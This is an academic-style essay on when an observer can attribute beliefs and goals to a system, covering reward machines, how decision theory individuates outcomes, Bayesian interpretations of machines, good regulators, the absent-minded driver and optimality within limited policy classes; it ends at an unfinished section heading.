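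Making a goal expressible doesn't make it easy to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points, for a reward of 1,000 per lap. A standard learner that was given the machine state did no better than random after 30 million steps. Another method used each experience to learn about every machine state, so it could learn even from reaching one point by accident while heading for the other. It averaged nine laps per attempt by the end of training.

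A finite-state machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how often a robot has visited a place if that number can keep growing. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) removes this limit by replacing the finite-state machine with a more powerful monitoring language. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals and found that reward machines and several alternatives can each express something the others can't. The most general methods can express everything the weaker ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm could optimise them in general.

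In all these cases a designer decides what to remember. Haskell (2026) instead derives the memory from the agent's preferences in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. Two histories count as the same if they end in the same physical state, if the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan comes next, and if this remains true after any further step. Merging such histories leaves the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate its plans step by step. For the honest borrower, all the histories in which the debt is unpaid could merge into one if nothing else about them matters.

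Needing little memory does not distinguish real goals, because the twitcher can have a small reward machine too. A machine with four states, which records the two rooms before the present one, is enough for the seven patterns. Haskell's method is no stricter, because it compares only histories of the same length, so the agent always knows the time. If the twitcher's goal is a timetable, it needs only the room and the time, which is no more memory than the patroller's goal takes. Haskell also starts from preferences already supplied, whereas the observer of a robot is trying to find out whether the robot has any.

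### How finely may outcomes be described?

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about a similar problem, which is what counts as an *outcome*, the thing an agent prefers or disprefers. In a well-known example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them. She tosses the coin, and one child wins. The other protests that the mother prefers tossing a coin to simply handing over the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses, because the child has already had a fair chance.

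If the outcome is only who gets the treat, the mother violates the independence axiom. She finds the two outcomes equally good, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss, but she prefers the toss. Machina thought it reasonable to let a past risk count, and rejected the principle that someone partway through a series of decisions should consider only what can still happen. Defenders of the axioms can instead include the toss in the description of the outcome. "The child gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the child gets the treat without one" are then different outcomes, and the mother's preferences fit the axioms.

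Any circular preferences can be made transitive by splitting an outcome according to what the alternative was, so transitivity forbids nothing once all such splits are allowed. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) contrasts two cases. Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that cities bore him, mountains frighten him, and staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Splitting "home" into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version removes the circle. Herb, who wants only a high return on his money, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen" removes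 his circle too.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find the same triviality in an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest when only that and the middle one are on offer. This breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. If the options are redescribed as "the largest slice" and "the next-to-largest slice", the guest has chosen the next-to-largest both times. But the two plates then no longer offer comparable sets of options, so the rule holds only because it never applies.

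Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes, because cowardice is a reason to care which alternative he rejected. Herb may not split "Fiat", because he cares only about returns and the rejected alternative doesn't affect the return on Fiat shares. The rule would presumably allow the mother's distinction too, since fairness is a reason to care how the treat was won.

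Broome's rule requires a prior judgement about which differences are worth caring about, which brings in values from outside the agent's preferences. Broome accepted this and even insisted on it. It conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists take from David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and that reason can only require an agent's preferences to be consistent. Filipović objects that the judgement may be circular. Suppose Maurice wants to avoid staying at home after refusing the mountains only because he would then watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. Whether this makes staying at home a worse outcome depends on whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, which the rule was supposed to settle.

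James Dreier finds Hume's view attractive, and in *Rational preference* (1996) he looked for a limit that would respect it. Filipović describes Dreier's criterion as based on *non-practical preferences*. These are preferences between options that no single choice could offer, such as staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the mountains. If Maurice has such a preference, the outcomes differ for him, whether or not anyone else approves.

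Filipović thinks that all such limits either allow too much or lack a justification, and suggests that we instead stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules like transitivity apply in some areas of choice and not in others. Baccelli and Mongin would judge each redescription by what happens when a full theory of choice incorporates it. They find that some redescriptions hold up much better than others.

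### Broome's rule and the two robots

To apply Broome's rule to the robots, we have to decide whether it is rational to care if the robot entered R from L or was already there. It is rational for a night watchman to care, because a room left alone for a while may have been burgled. It is hard to think of a reason to care about the twitcher's seven patterns. So the rule gives the expected answer, that the patroller has a goal and the twitcher doesn't.

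But that reason depends on burglars, and the robot's movements don't show whether there are any. Suppose the building has nothing to steal, and parcels arrive in the rooms and at the times on the twitcher's timetable. Following the timetable is then sensible and patrolling is pointless, though neither robot has changed its behaviour. Dreier's criterion doesn't require a story about burglars or parcels, but it does require the agent's own preferences. We can at least ask Maurice about his, whereas the robot's preferences are what the observer is trying to discover.

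A fit is better evidence if the observer chooses the domain of the goal before watching the robot. For example, the observer might decide in advance to consider only goals about the last two rooms. Only five of the 1,024 possible runs can then be strictly best, so a robot that tosses a fair coin at each step has about a 0.5% chance of producing one of them. A fit is therefore good evidence against the coin. With a clock in the state, all 1,024 runs fit, so a fit is not evidence of anything. Choosing the four-room reward after seeing the twitcher's run is no better, since it repeats Herb's trick with the shares.

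Evidence that the robot doesn't move at random, as if by coin flips, is still not evidence that it has a goal. A short circuit could make the robot patrol perfectly, just as jammed wheels could keep the settler in R, and the observer would have to look inside to find out whether a fault like this was the cause.

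## What happens to beliefs and goals when the system's internal state is enlarged?

The toy robot contains gears, voltages and perhaps a log of the rooms it has entered. No voltage is labelled as the belief that the robot is in R, so an observer has to supply a translation from physical states to beliefs, and that translation can be wrong. Suppose 5 volts stands for near-certainty that the robot is in R, and 1 volt for near-certainty that it is in L. If the robot gets a clear view of room L and the voltage rises from 1 to 5, the translation doesn't fit the machine. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turned this idea into an exact test, which we can use to work out what changes when the robot acquires a log.

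### Reading beliefs into a machine

Here, a *machine* is anything with internal states and inputs. The probability that it goes from state y to state y′ on input s is γ(y′ | y, s). To interpret the machine, the observer has to provide an interpretation map and a model. The map ψ gives the probability ψ(h | y) that the machine in state y supposedly assigns to a hidden fact h. The model describes how the hidden facts change and how they produce inputs.

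Together, the map and the model determine what the machine should expect when it is in state y. Let P_y(h′, s) be the probability, under the interpretation, that the next input is s and the hidden fact is then h′. Let P_y(s) be the probability of that input alone. For machines with finitely many states, the interpretation is consistent if, for all states, inputs and hidden facts,

$$\gamma(y' \mid y, s) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; P_y(h', s) = P_y(s)\,\psi(h' \mid y')$$

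If input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then the belief attributed to y′ must be the belief attributed to y, updated on s by Bayes' rule.

If P_y(s) is zero, both sides of the condition are zero, so it puts no limit on the new belief. Virgo and colleagues call such an input *subjectively impossible*. In one of their examples, a machine has two possible hidden facts, each of which always produces its own signal. A single signal takes the machine from undecided to certain. If the opposite signal then arrives, Bayes' theorem does not determine the new belief, so the next state may carry any belief.

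The consistency condition doesn't involve the real environment, so an interpretation can be consistent even if all the beliefs in it are false. A machine can also have several consistent interpretations. Virgo and colleagues point out that the machine's internal dynamics can't determine which is correct, but leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as what its designer intended.

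A log that never affects the robot's movements doesn't appear in the purely behavioural descriptions that McGregor and colleagues use, but an interpretation map has to assign a belief to every state of the log.

### Machines in which any state can follow any other

Some machines allow only one belief. Suppose that every state can follow every state under every input, and pick any state y. The probabilities P_y(s) sum to 1, so at least one input s has a probability above zero. That input can take the machine from y to every state y′, so the condition applies to all of them, and dividing by P_y(s) gives

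$$\psi(h' \mid y') = \frac{P_y(h', s)}{P_y(s)}$$

The right side doesn't depend on y′, so the interpretation map must assign the same belief to every state, and nothing that happens to the machine can change that belief. Virgo and colleagues call such a map trivial.

This result holds for any transition probabilities above zero. If stray radiation could turn any pattern stored in a memory chip into any other, even with a probability of one in a trillion, then by this test the chip couldn't carry beliefs that change, even if it worked perfectly for decades. The test seems too strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating, and the chip might meet those.

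### Two counting machines

Two machines from the same paper show how the choice of state affects which beliefs are possible. Both receive a stream of plus and minus signals. The pair counter stores two numbers (i, j), adding 1 to i for every plus and 1 to j for every minus. The difference counter stores only k, the number of pluses minus the number of minuses.

One interpretation of the pair counter is that it is estimating the bias of a coin. Let h be the unknown probability of a plus. In state (i, j), the machine's belief about h is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

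$$h^{\,i-1}(1-h)^{\,j-1}$$

The mean of this distribution is i/(i + j). The counts start at (1, 1), where every bias is equally plausible. By Bayes' theorem, observing a plus multiplies the density by h, which raises the first exponent by one and gives the belief attached to (i + 1, j). Observing a minus multiplies it by 1 − h and gives the belief attached to (i, j + 1). The interpretation is therefore consistent.

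The difference counter has an interpretation with only two hypotheses. The signals come either from a plus source, which emits a plus with probability 0.75, or from a minus source, which emits one with probability 0.25. The two are equally likely at k = 0. A plus is three times as likely to come from the plus source, so every plus triples the odds in its favour and every minus divides them by three. After a net count of k the odds are 3^k to 1, and the probability of the plus source is

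$$\psi(\text{plus source} \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1+3^k}$$

At k = 2 this is 9/10. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix must contain an error, because its two probabilities add up to one half.) We can check the consistency condition at k = 2, where the machine should expect a plus with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If a plus arrives, the probability of the plus source becomes 0.675/0.70, or 27/28, which is what the formula gives for k = 3.

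| State of the pair counter | Difference k | Probability of the plus source | Mean estimate of the coin's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| (5, 3) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| (12, 10) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.545 |

The difference counter can't support the coin interpretation, because it is in the same state in all three rows and the coin interpretation requires a different belief in each. Changing the starting belief doesn't help much. A plus followed by a minus returns the counter to its old state, so the belief must also return to its old value. But those two signals multiply the belief in each bias h by h(1 − h), so the belief stays the same only if h(1 − h) is equal for every possible bias. Excluding coins that always land the same way, that allows at most two biases, b and 1 − b. The pair 0.75 and 0.25 works, and so does 0.9 and 0.1, which would make the belief at k = 2 equal to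 81/82. The difference counter therefore has infinitely many interpretations, but it can't be interpreted as estimating a bias that could be anything between 0 and 1.

The restriction arises because the state doesn't preserve everything about the past, and the observer has to assign the same belief to any two pasts that lead to the same state. The pair counter merges only pasts that contain the same signals in a different order. The difference counter also merges pasts with different totals but the same difference, such as four pluses and two minuses with eleven pluses and nine minuses.

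### What a finer machine inherits

The difference counter's state can be computed from the pair counter's, since k = i − j. Virgo and colleagues use this to give the pair counter a second interpretation, in which state (i, j) is assigned the belief that the difference counter has in state i − j. This is consistent because updating the pair and then subtracting gives the same number as subtracting first and then updating the difference. One observer can therefore describe the machine in state (12, 10) as 90% sure of the plus source, while another describes it as estimating a bias of about 0.545. They present this example as a teaser and leave the general theory to later work.

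For finite machines, the consistency condition implies a general rule for carrying an interpretation over from a coarser machine to a finer one. Let g be a function that sends each state x of the finer machine to a state g(x) of the coarser one. Suppose that whenever an input can take the finer machine from x to x′, the same input can take the coarser one from g(x) to g(x′). If we give each x the belief assigned to g(x), the condition for the step from x to x′ is the same equation as the condition for the step from g(x) to g(x′). That equation already holds, so the interpretation also works for the finer machine.

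Later papers supply much of the theory behind this. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a map between deterministic systems by a similar requirement: updating and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then updating. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, describes an ideal reasoner whose state is its belief, and argues that any machine with a suitable map into the ideal reasoner also models the hidden process. One such machine is the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering, which stores only the mean and covariances of a bell-shaped distribution. The map turns those numbers into the distribution. Maps of this kind can be chained, so a finer machine that maps onto a Kalman filter also maps into the ideal reasoner.

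Applying the rule to a whole history is a further inference. If a deterministic machine has a fixed starting state, its inputs so far determine its current state, so there is a function from lists of inputs to the machine's states. A logger is a machine whose state is the complete list of its inputs. It therefore maps onto the pair counter, the difference counter and every other deterministic machine with the same inputs, and it inherits all of their interpretations.

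The observer can also attribute beliefs to the logger without borrowing them from another machine. The observer chooses any model and any starting belief, then uses Bayes' theorem to update that belief on the signals in each list, and assigns the result to that list. Different pasts always lead to different lists, so the observer never has to reconcile two beliefs for the same list.

Inheritance fails if the added variables interfere with the old ones. Suppose someone adds a battery to the description of the difference counter and finds that the counter stops counting when the battery is flat. A plus then sometimes leaves k unchanged, which can't happen in the original description, so the finer machine doesn't map onto the coarser one. But then the original description was wrong. Preservation covers only attributions that were correct to begin with, so neither the battery nor the settler's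 jammed wheels are counterexamples to it.

A more detailed system can inherit a simpler system's ignorance as well as its knowledge. Baltieri and colleagues prove that when one system without inputs maps onto a simpler one, an observer can interpret the simpler system as having beliefs about the more detailed one. For example, if a 12-hour clock ticks in step with a 24-hour clock and shows 3, an observer can interpret it as believing that the 24-hour clock shows either 3 or 15. The 24-hour clock inherits this interpretation, so an observer could consistently describe it as unsure whether it shows 3 or 15, even when it shows 15. In the same way, an observer can describe a robot with a perfect log as having forgotten most of what the log contains.

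### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates its beliefs has no goal. To have one under the definition of Biehl and Virgo, it must also solve a POMDP that the observer supplies, meaning that its outputs are optimal given its beliefs. The consistency test now has to take the effects of the machine's own actions into account. If ω(y) is the machine's output in state y, and π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP, then every state must satisfy

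$$\omega(y) = \pi^*(\psi(y))$$

Biehl and Virgo build an example from a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. Their machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is at or above that value.

Under the equation, the optimal policy depends only on the belief, so two enlarged states with the same belief must produce the same output. Suppose that before each signal, the pair counter can bet that it will be a plus. It wins $2 if it is right and loses $3 if it is wrong, so betting pays when the probability of a plus is above 0.6. On the inherited two-source interpretation, that probability is 0.70 in both (5, 3) and (12, 10), so the machine should bet in both. On the coin interpretation, it is 0.625 in (5, 3) and 0.545 in (12, 10), so the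 machine should bet only in (5, 3).

If the machine bets in (5, 3) but not in (12, 10), an observer can't keep the two-source interpretation by choosing a different reward, because the two states carry the same belief and any optimal policy would treat them alike. Outputs can therefore rule out interpretations that the beliefs alone leave open, but they don't always do so. If the machine instead earns $1 for correctly calling the next signal, the best call under both interpretations is plus when i is larger than j and minus when j is larger. A machine that follows this rule fits both interpretations, though its level of confidence differs between them.

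Goals carry over from a coarser machine to a finer one if the finer machine also produces, in each state x, the same output that the coarser machine produces in g(x). Adding a log that the robot never consults meets this extra requirement, so any goal that an observer had correctly attributed to the robot is preserved. The log's extra states also allow new interpretations.

Under this definition, deterministic machines have trivial goals even before their state is enlarged, so any loss of discrimination due to trivial goals doesn't start with the extra interpretations. The following construction is an example. It is not in Biehl and Virgo's paper, though the theorem on deterministic policies suggests something like it. The hidden state is an imaginary copy of the machine that receives the same inputs and updates by the same rule, and all inputs are equally likely. When the machine is in state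 y, it is interpreted as being certain that the copy is in y too. The reward is 1 if the machine gives the output it would give in the copy's state, and 0 otherwise. These beliefs are consistent, and the machine always earns the full reward.

A step counter gives the twitcher enough internal state for this. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the observer can invent the hidden states, so the reward can depend on more than the room the agent is currently in.

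A random system may not solve any POMDP in this sense, even when its state is enlarged. Suppose a robot tosses a coin after every input and moves only if it lands heads. The same state and input can then lead to two states with different outputs. At least one input is subjectively possible, and after that input both states must carry the same updated belief. The optimal policy would then give them the same output, but the robot doesn't, so it doesn't solve any POMDP. Adding a log of its tosses to its state doesn't change this, because two logs that differ only in the latest toss must still carry the same belief.

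Some systems therefore lack goals both before and after the enlargement, but this result depends on two choices. The first is to treat the coin as part of the robot. If the observer treats the coin's result as an input instead, the robot becomes deterministic and acquires a trivial goal. The second is to allow only one output for each belief. Biehl and Virgo chose deterministic outputs for the machines they were studying, and they note that other choices may suit other cases. If a policy could choose at random between equally good actions, the coin-tossing robot would count as having a goal, with a reward of zero.

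### Regulators and doorstops

So far the beliefs have needed no connection to the real environment, but a result about regulation provides one. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that can regulate a system well must be a model of it. They proved this only for regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, and researchers later built many simple robots that performed tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers every good regulator, but in their version the model is part of the observer's interpretation.

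They consider a deterministic agent in state x and an environment in state y. The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y), such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a *good regulator* if G contains a non-empty set of pairs R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. From these two sets the observer can read off a belief and a goal for each state of the agent:

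$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\} \qquad \phi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in G\,\}$$

The belief ψ(x) is the set of states the environment might be in, with no probabilities attached, and φ(x) is the set of states that would satisfy the goal. Because R lies inside G, the agent always believes its goal is satisfied.

The beliefs also update correctly. After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its next belief must include every new environment state compatible with the action and the reading. It may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting something. The beliefs include all the required states, for every state and reading, exactly when the agent and environment can't leave R. This gives the theorem that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can use R and G to interpret it as having consistent beliefs about the environment according to which its goal is always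 satisfied.

The theorem links success to belief, so an agent that keeps a real room at the right temperature must admit an interpretation in which its beliefs are about that room. The good set may also refer to the agent's own state, so the theorem covers an animal that regulates its body temperature. Enlarging the internal state can therefore widen the domain of the goal. If the patroller stores the last room it was in, the good set can contain every pair in which the present room differs from the stored one. No good set can express that goal if neither the patroller nor its environment records the last room.

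Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial, such as the model of a doorstop, which has only one state. The doorstop counts as a good regulator because it holds the door open, but its belief never changes, and they see little reason to take the interpretation seriously. Similarly, the settler with jammed wheels stays in R, so an observer can interpret it as believing that it is in R and wanting to be there. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and who solves the case by acting on them.

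The doorstop's belief becomes less trivial if we enlarge its state. Suppose each gust pushes the door against the doorstop and leaves one scratch, and we count the scratches as part of the doorstop's state. The old attribution still works, since an observer can ignore the scratches. But the observer can also choose an R in which the number of scratches always equals the number of gusts so far. A doorstop with seven scratches then believes that there have been seven gusts. This belief is true and responds to evidence, even though the doorstop does exactly what it did before.

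Enlarging the state preserved the old attribution and added a new one, as it did for the counters. The new attribution is no better evidence that the doorstop is an agent, so accurate beliefs that change can't be what separates the detective from the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, meaning how far it solves its task through complex feedback between its internal state and the world. They don't yet have a precise definition. Under any reasonable definition, the scratches wouldn't make the doorstop more intertwined, because they have no effect on the door, and neither would a log that the robot never reads make the robot more intertwined.

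## What changes when memory is limited?

Adding a log that a robot never reads doesn't rule out any goal an observer could already attribute to the robot, as long as the observer doesn't expect the robot to use the log. But observers who treat the whole history as the state often do expect this, because they compare the robot with policies that depend on the whole history, and a goal that fit its behaviour before may then no longer fit. The standard example is a driver with no memory.

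### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning the trip home. Home is off the second junction of the motorway and is worth 4. Leaving at the first junction leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. On reaching a junction, the driver can't tell which one it is or remember having passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids, so the driver can't leave a note on the dashboard.

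Without chance, the driver has to do the same thing at both junctions. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Tossing a coin at each junction is better. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the trip ends at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p², so the expected value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best policy is to continue with probability 2/3. This earns 4/3 on average, compared with 1.25 for a fair coin. A driver who remembers can continue at the first junction, leave at the second and earn 4.

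To benefit from randomising, the driver has to toss again at each junction. If the driver tosses only once, in the bar, to choose between always leaving and always continuing, the expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choice can be strictly better only if an agent may face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising, even in a POMDP. Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) argues that a randomising device helps an agent with finite memory even if the agent is ideal in every other way.

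### Adding the history to the driver's state

Suppose the car contains a recorder that counts the junctions it has passed, but the driver can't see the count. If an observer treats the recorder as part of the driver's state, that state includes the relevant history, and "continue if the count is 0, leave if it is 1" becomes a function of the state. This policy earns 4, which is 2⅔ more than tossing coins. Tossing coins is the best a driver without memory can do, but it looks like a mistake if the observer credits the driver with the history.

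Choosing different values for the three destinations doesn't help the observer much. The coin-tossing driver reaches the disastrous area on 3/9 of trips, home on 2/9 and the motel on 4/9. A driver with memory could reach any of these places every time, so spreading the trips over all three is optimal only if all three are worth the same. The observer therefore has to treat the driver as indifferent between them, although the driver still wants to get home.

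The observer could have avoided this failure of preservation by counting the recorder as part of the driver's state but describing the driver as not knowing what the recorder contains. The wish to get home disappears from the observer's description only when the observer compares the driver with drivers who can read the recorder.

### What the driver can choose at a junction

The observer also has to decide how much of the plan the driver can change during the trip. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on 2/3 of trips, so 3/5 of arrivals at a junction are at the first. Suppose the driver stops at a junction, believes there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first, and reconsiders. If the new choice will also apply at any later junction, the best probability of continuing drops from 2/3 to 1/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan despite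 having learned nothing unexpected.

Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. In their analysis, a driver at one junction can't control what happens at the other. If the driver takes any later choice as fixed by the plan, leaving and continuing both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so the driver has no reason to deviate.

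*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein's response to their critics, compares several such approaches. Under most, the driver should leave with probability 1/3, as originally planned. Under one, which assumes that a new choice also binds the driver later, the probability is 5/9. Evaluated from the bar, that policy is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19. An observer who sees a driver leave at 5/9 of junctions can still attribute the goal of getting home, but only by assuming that the driver chooses at the junctions and not in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein write that rationality is "always defined with respect to choice, given a set of alternatives".

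### Optimality within a restricted class

McGregor and colleagues make the set of alternatives part of their definition. Let T be a class of policies, such as those that need at most n memory states, and let S(π, ε) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in environment ε. A policy π in T is optimal within T if

$$S(\pi',\varepsilon) \le S(\pi,\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ in } T$$

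*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison to look for intentions. An agent shows evidence of intending a result if its policy makes that result as likely as any policy in a chosen set would.

A policy that is optimal within a large class is also optimal within any smaller class that contains it, because every policy in the smaller class is also in the larger one. So if the goal and the environment stay fixed, crediting a system with more memory can remove that goal but never add it. Widening the domain on which goals are defined, however, adds goals. Counting the history as state often increases the memory and widens the domain at once, so it can take away the driver's goal of getting home and give the twitcher a new goal.

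McGregor and colleagues' version of the problem has a motorway with infinitely many identical exits, and the driver succeeds only by leaving at the second. A memoryless driver who continues past each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the uniquely optimal memoryless policy. The theorem that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal doesn't apply here, because the policies that average out to the coin-tossing one include some, such as "continue once, then leave", that need memory and so are excluded.

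### Updating as if success had not yet occurred

If an observer attributes a goal and some beliefs to a system, we would expect an updated version of that attribution to fit the system a moment later. McGregor and colleagues prove that it always does when the class contains all policies and the observer uses a rule they call *value-laden filtering*. Under this rule, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to condition the attributed beliefs on the system's latest action and observation, and on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. The observer makes this assumption even if success has occurred, because the system never sees the success signal.

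McGregor and colleagues explain the need for this rule with an example in which an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. At the first step, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. Action A brings a second success in X, and action B brings a first success in Y, but the agent can't tell X from Y. The best agent acts as if it were in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian updating makes X 90% likely, because in X it has already achieved the goal. If the right action always works, an agent that chooses B is certain to achieve the goal, while one that chooses A achieves it with probability 0.9.

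An observer who prefers ordinary updating can get the same result by changing the attributed environment so that success can occur only once. The agent then has nothing left to gain in X, so B is again the better choice.

For a restricted class of policies, the rule is sure to work if the class is *closed under splicing*. Two policies can be spliced at any sequence of observations and actions that both could produce. The spliced policy follows one of them until exactly that sequence has occurred, and the other from then on. A class is closed under splicing if it contains every policy made this way from its members. Suppose a policy in such a class is optimal at the start, but after some sequence a different continuation would be better. Splicing in that continuation would give a policy that is better from the start and, by closure, also in the class. This contradicts the assumption that the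 original policy was optimal.

Memoryless policies are not closed under splicing, because switching from one to another partway through can produce a policy that needs memory. For example, one driver continues with probability 0.9 at every junction, and another continues with probability 0.1. A driver who follows the first policy until continuing once, and then follows the second, has an 81% chance of succeeding by continuing at the first junction and leaving at the second. To follow this spliced policy, the driver has to remember whether they have already passed a junction.

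The updating rule fails here as well. After the fair-coin driver passes one exit, the updated belief is that leaving at the next one brings success. A memoryless driver who leaves with probability 0.99 would do better from there, so the fair coin is no longer optimal. The attribution was correct at the start of the trip, but the updated attribution doesn't fit the same driver.

The failure doesn't depend on randomness. In the smallest version of another example from McGregor and colleagues, a machine with two memory states must output "start" once and then keep repeating whichever of two colours it has just seen. Without randomness, each memory state produces one output, so the machine can't produce all three, and its best policy fails to repeat one of the colours. After the start, however, a two-state machine that repeats both colours, with only a tiny chance of outputting "start" again,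 would almost certainly succeed, so the original machine is no longer the best in its class.

| Claim | All policies | Memoryless policies only |
|---|---|---|
| Some deterministic policy is always among the best | True | False |
| Only deterministic policies can be uniquely best | True | False |
| Every deterministic policy in the class is uniquely best for some goal | True | True |
| Value-laden filtering always gives an attribution that still fits | True | False |

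The first three claims also hold for any class that includes every deterministic policy. Closure under splicing is enough for the fourth but isn't necessary. The class of policies that may make only one random choice in their lifetime isn't closed under splicing, but McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the updating rule works for it.

### Recording a history and being able to use it

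An observer who compares a system with every policy that depends on its history assumes that the system could have used that history. That assumption can be false even when the record is complete and accurate, as with the recorder in the car.

The record may even be inside the system's own memory. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every junction on the road but can't infer that the current one is the 17th. McGregor and colleagues mention a similar gap in their framework. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49, but their framework treats these as the same belief because both describe the same state of the world. It therefore can't describe a system that has the information but hasn't worked out what follows from it.

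Designers sometimes want a system to forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about the people it turned down. Suppose the hospital keeps a backup that the system can't open. When a rejected candidate returns, the system repeats its questions, even though the full history still exists. It would be wrong to conclude from this that saving time isn't one of its goals, because it can't read the earlier answers.

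An observer can test whether a system uses its record by altering the record and watching the system's behaviour. A change in behaviour shows that the system uses the record. If nothing changes, the system may be unable to read the record, or may not need to, like a settler whose only goal is to be in R.

### Can bounded rationality pick out the better attributions?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* for rational behaviour that is compatible with the information and computing capacity an organism actually has. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly proposes that an AI agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may explain why some attributions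 are better than others, though they have "only made a start" on it.

The driver shows how it might. Let home be worth h and the motel m, with m no more than half of h. The best probability of continuing is then

$$p = \frac{h}{2(h-m)}$$

If the driver wants to get home but can't tell the junctions apart, making the motel worthless should lower p from 2/3 to 1/2, and raising its value to 2 should make the driver always continue. Showing the driver the recorder should end the coin-tossing. An observer who assumed the driver had access to the history, and so inferred indifference, would have no reason to expect these changes. If they occur, the goal attribution that assumes limited memory is better by Dennett's standard, because it predicts more.

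But limiting the class doesn't eliminate trivial goals. The twitcher's policy is optimal for its trivial goal among all policies, so it is also optimal in any smaller class that includes it. A very small class makes the problem worse. If jammed wheels leave the settler with only one possible policy, that policy is optimal within its class for every goal, including the goal of being in L. The observer therefore needs evidence about the system's limits that doesn't come from the behaviour in question, such as a direct measurement of a robot's memory. Psychologists have the same problem. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation, and that some researchers narrow the field with assumptions about what the human mind can and cannot do.

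Another approach is to allow memory but subtract a penalty for the effort or equipment it requires. Remembering is worth 4 − 4/3 = 2⅔ to the driver, so tossing coins is the best policy overall if the penalty is larger than that and a mistake if it is smaller. The observer then has to know the size of the penalty, which may be no easier to find out than the limits of the driver's memory.

Even with the right class, few real systems are likely to be exactly optimal within it. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Tewolde and colleagues tried a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer, but it failed on all but tiny problems, so they settled for policies that the agent can't improve by deviating on a single occasion. A driver with limited time to think might also settle for a good policy, such as continuing with probability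 0.6. This earns 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.33, but under a definition that requires optimality, the driver isn't trying to get home.

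## Does a table with an entry for every possible past have goals?

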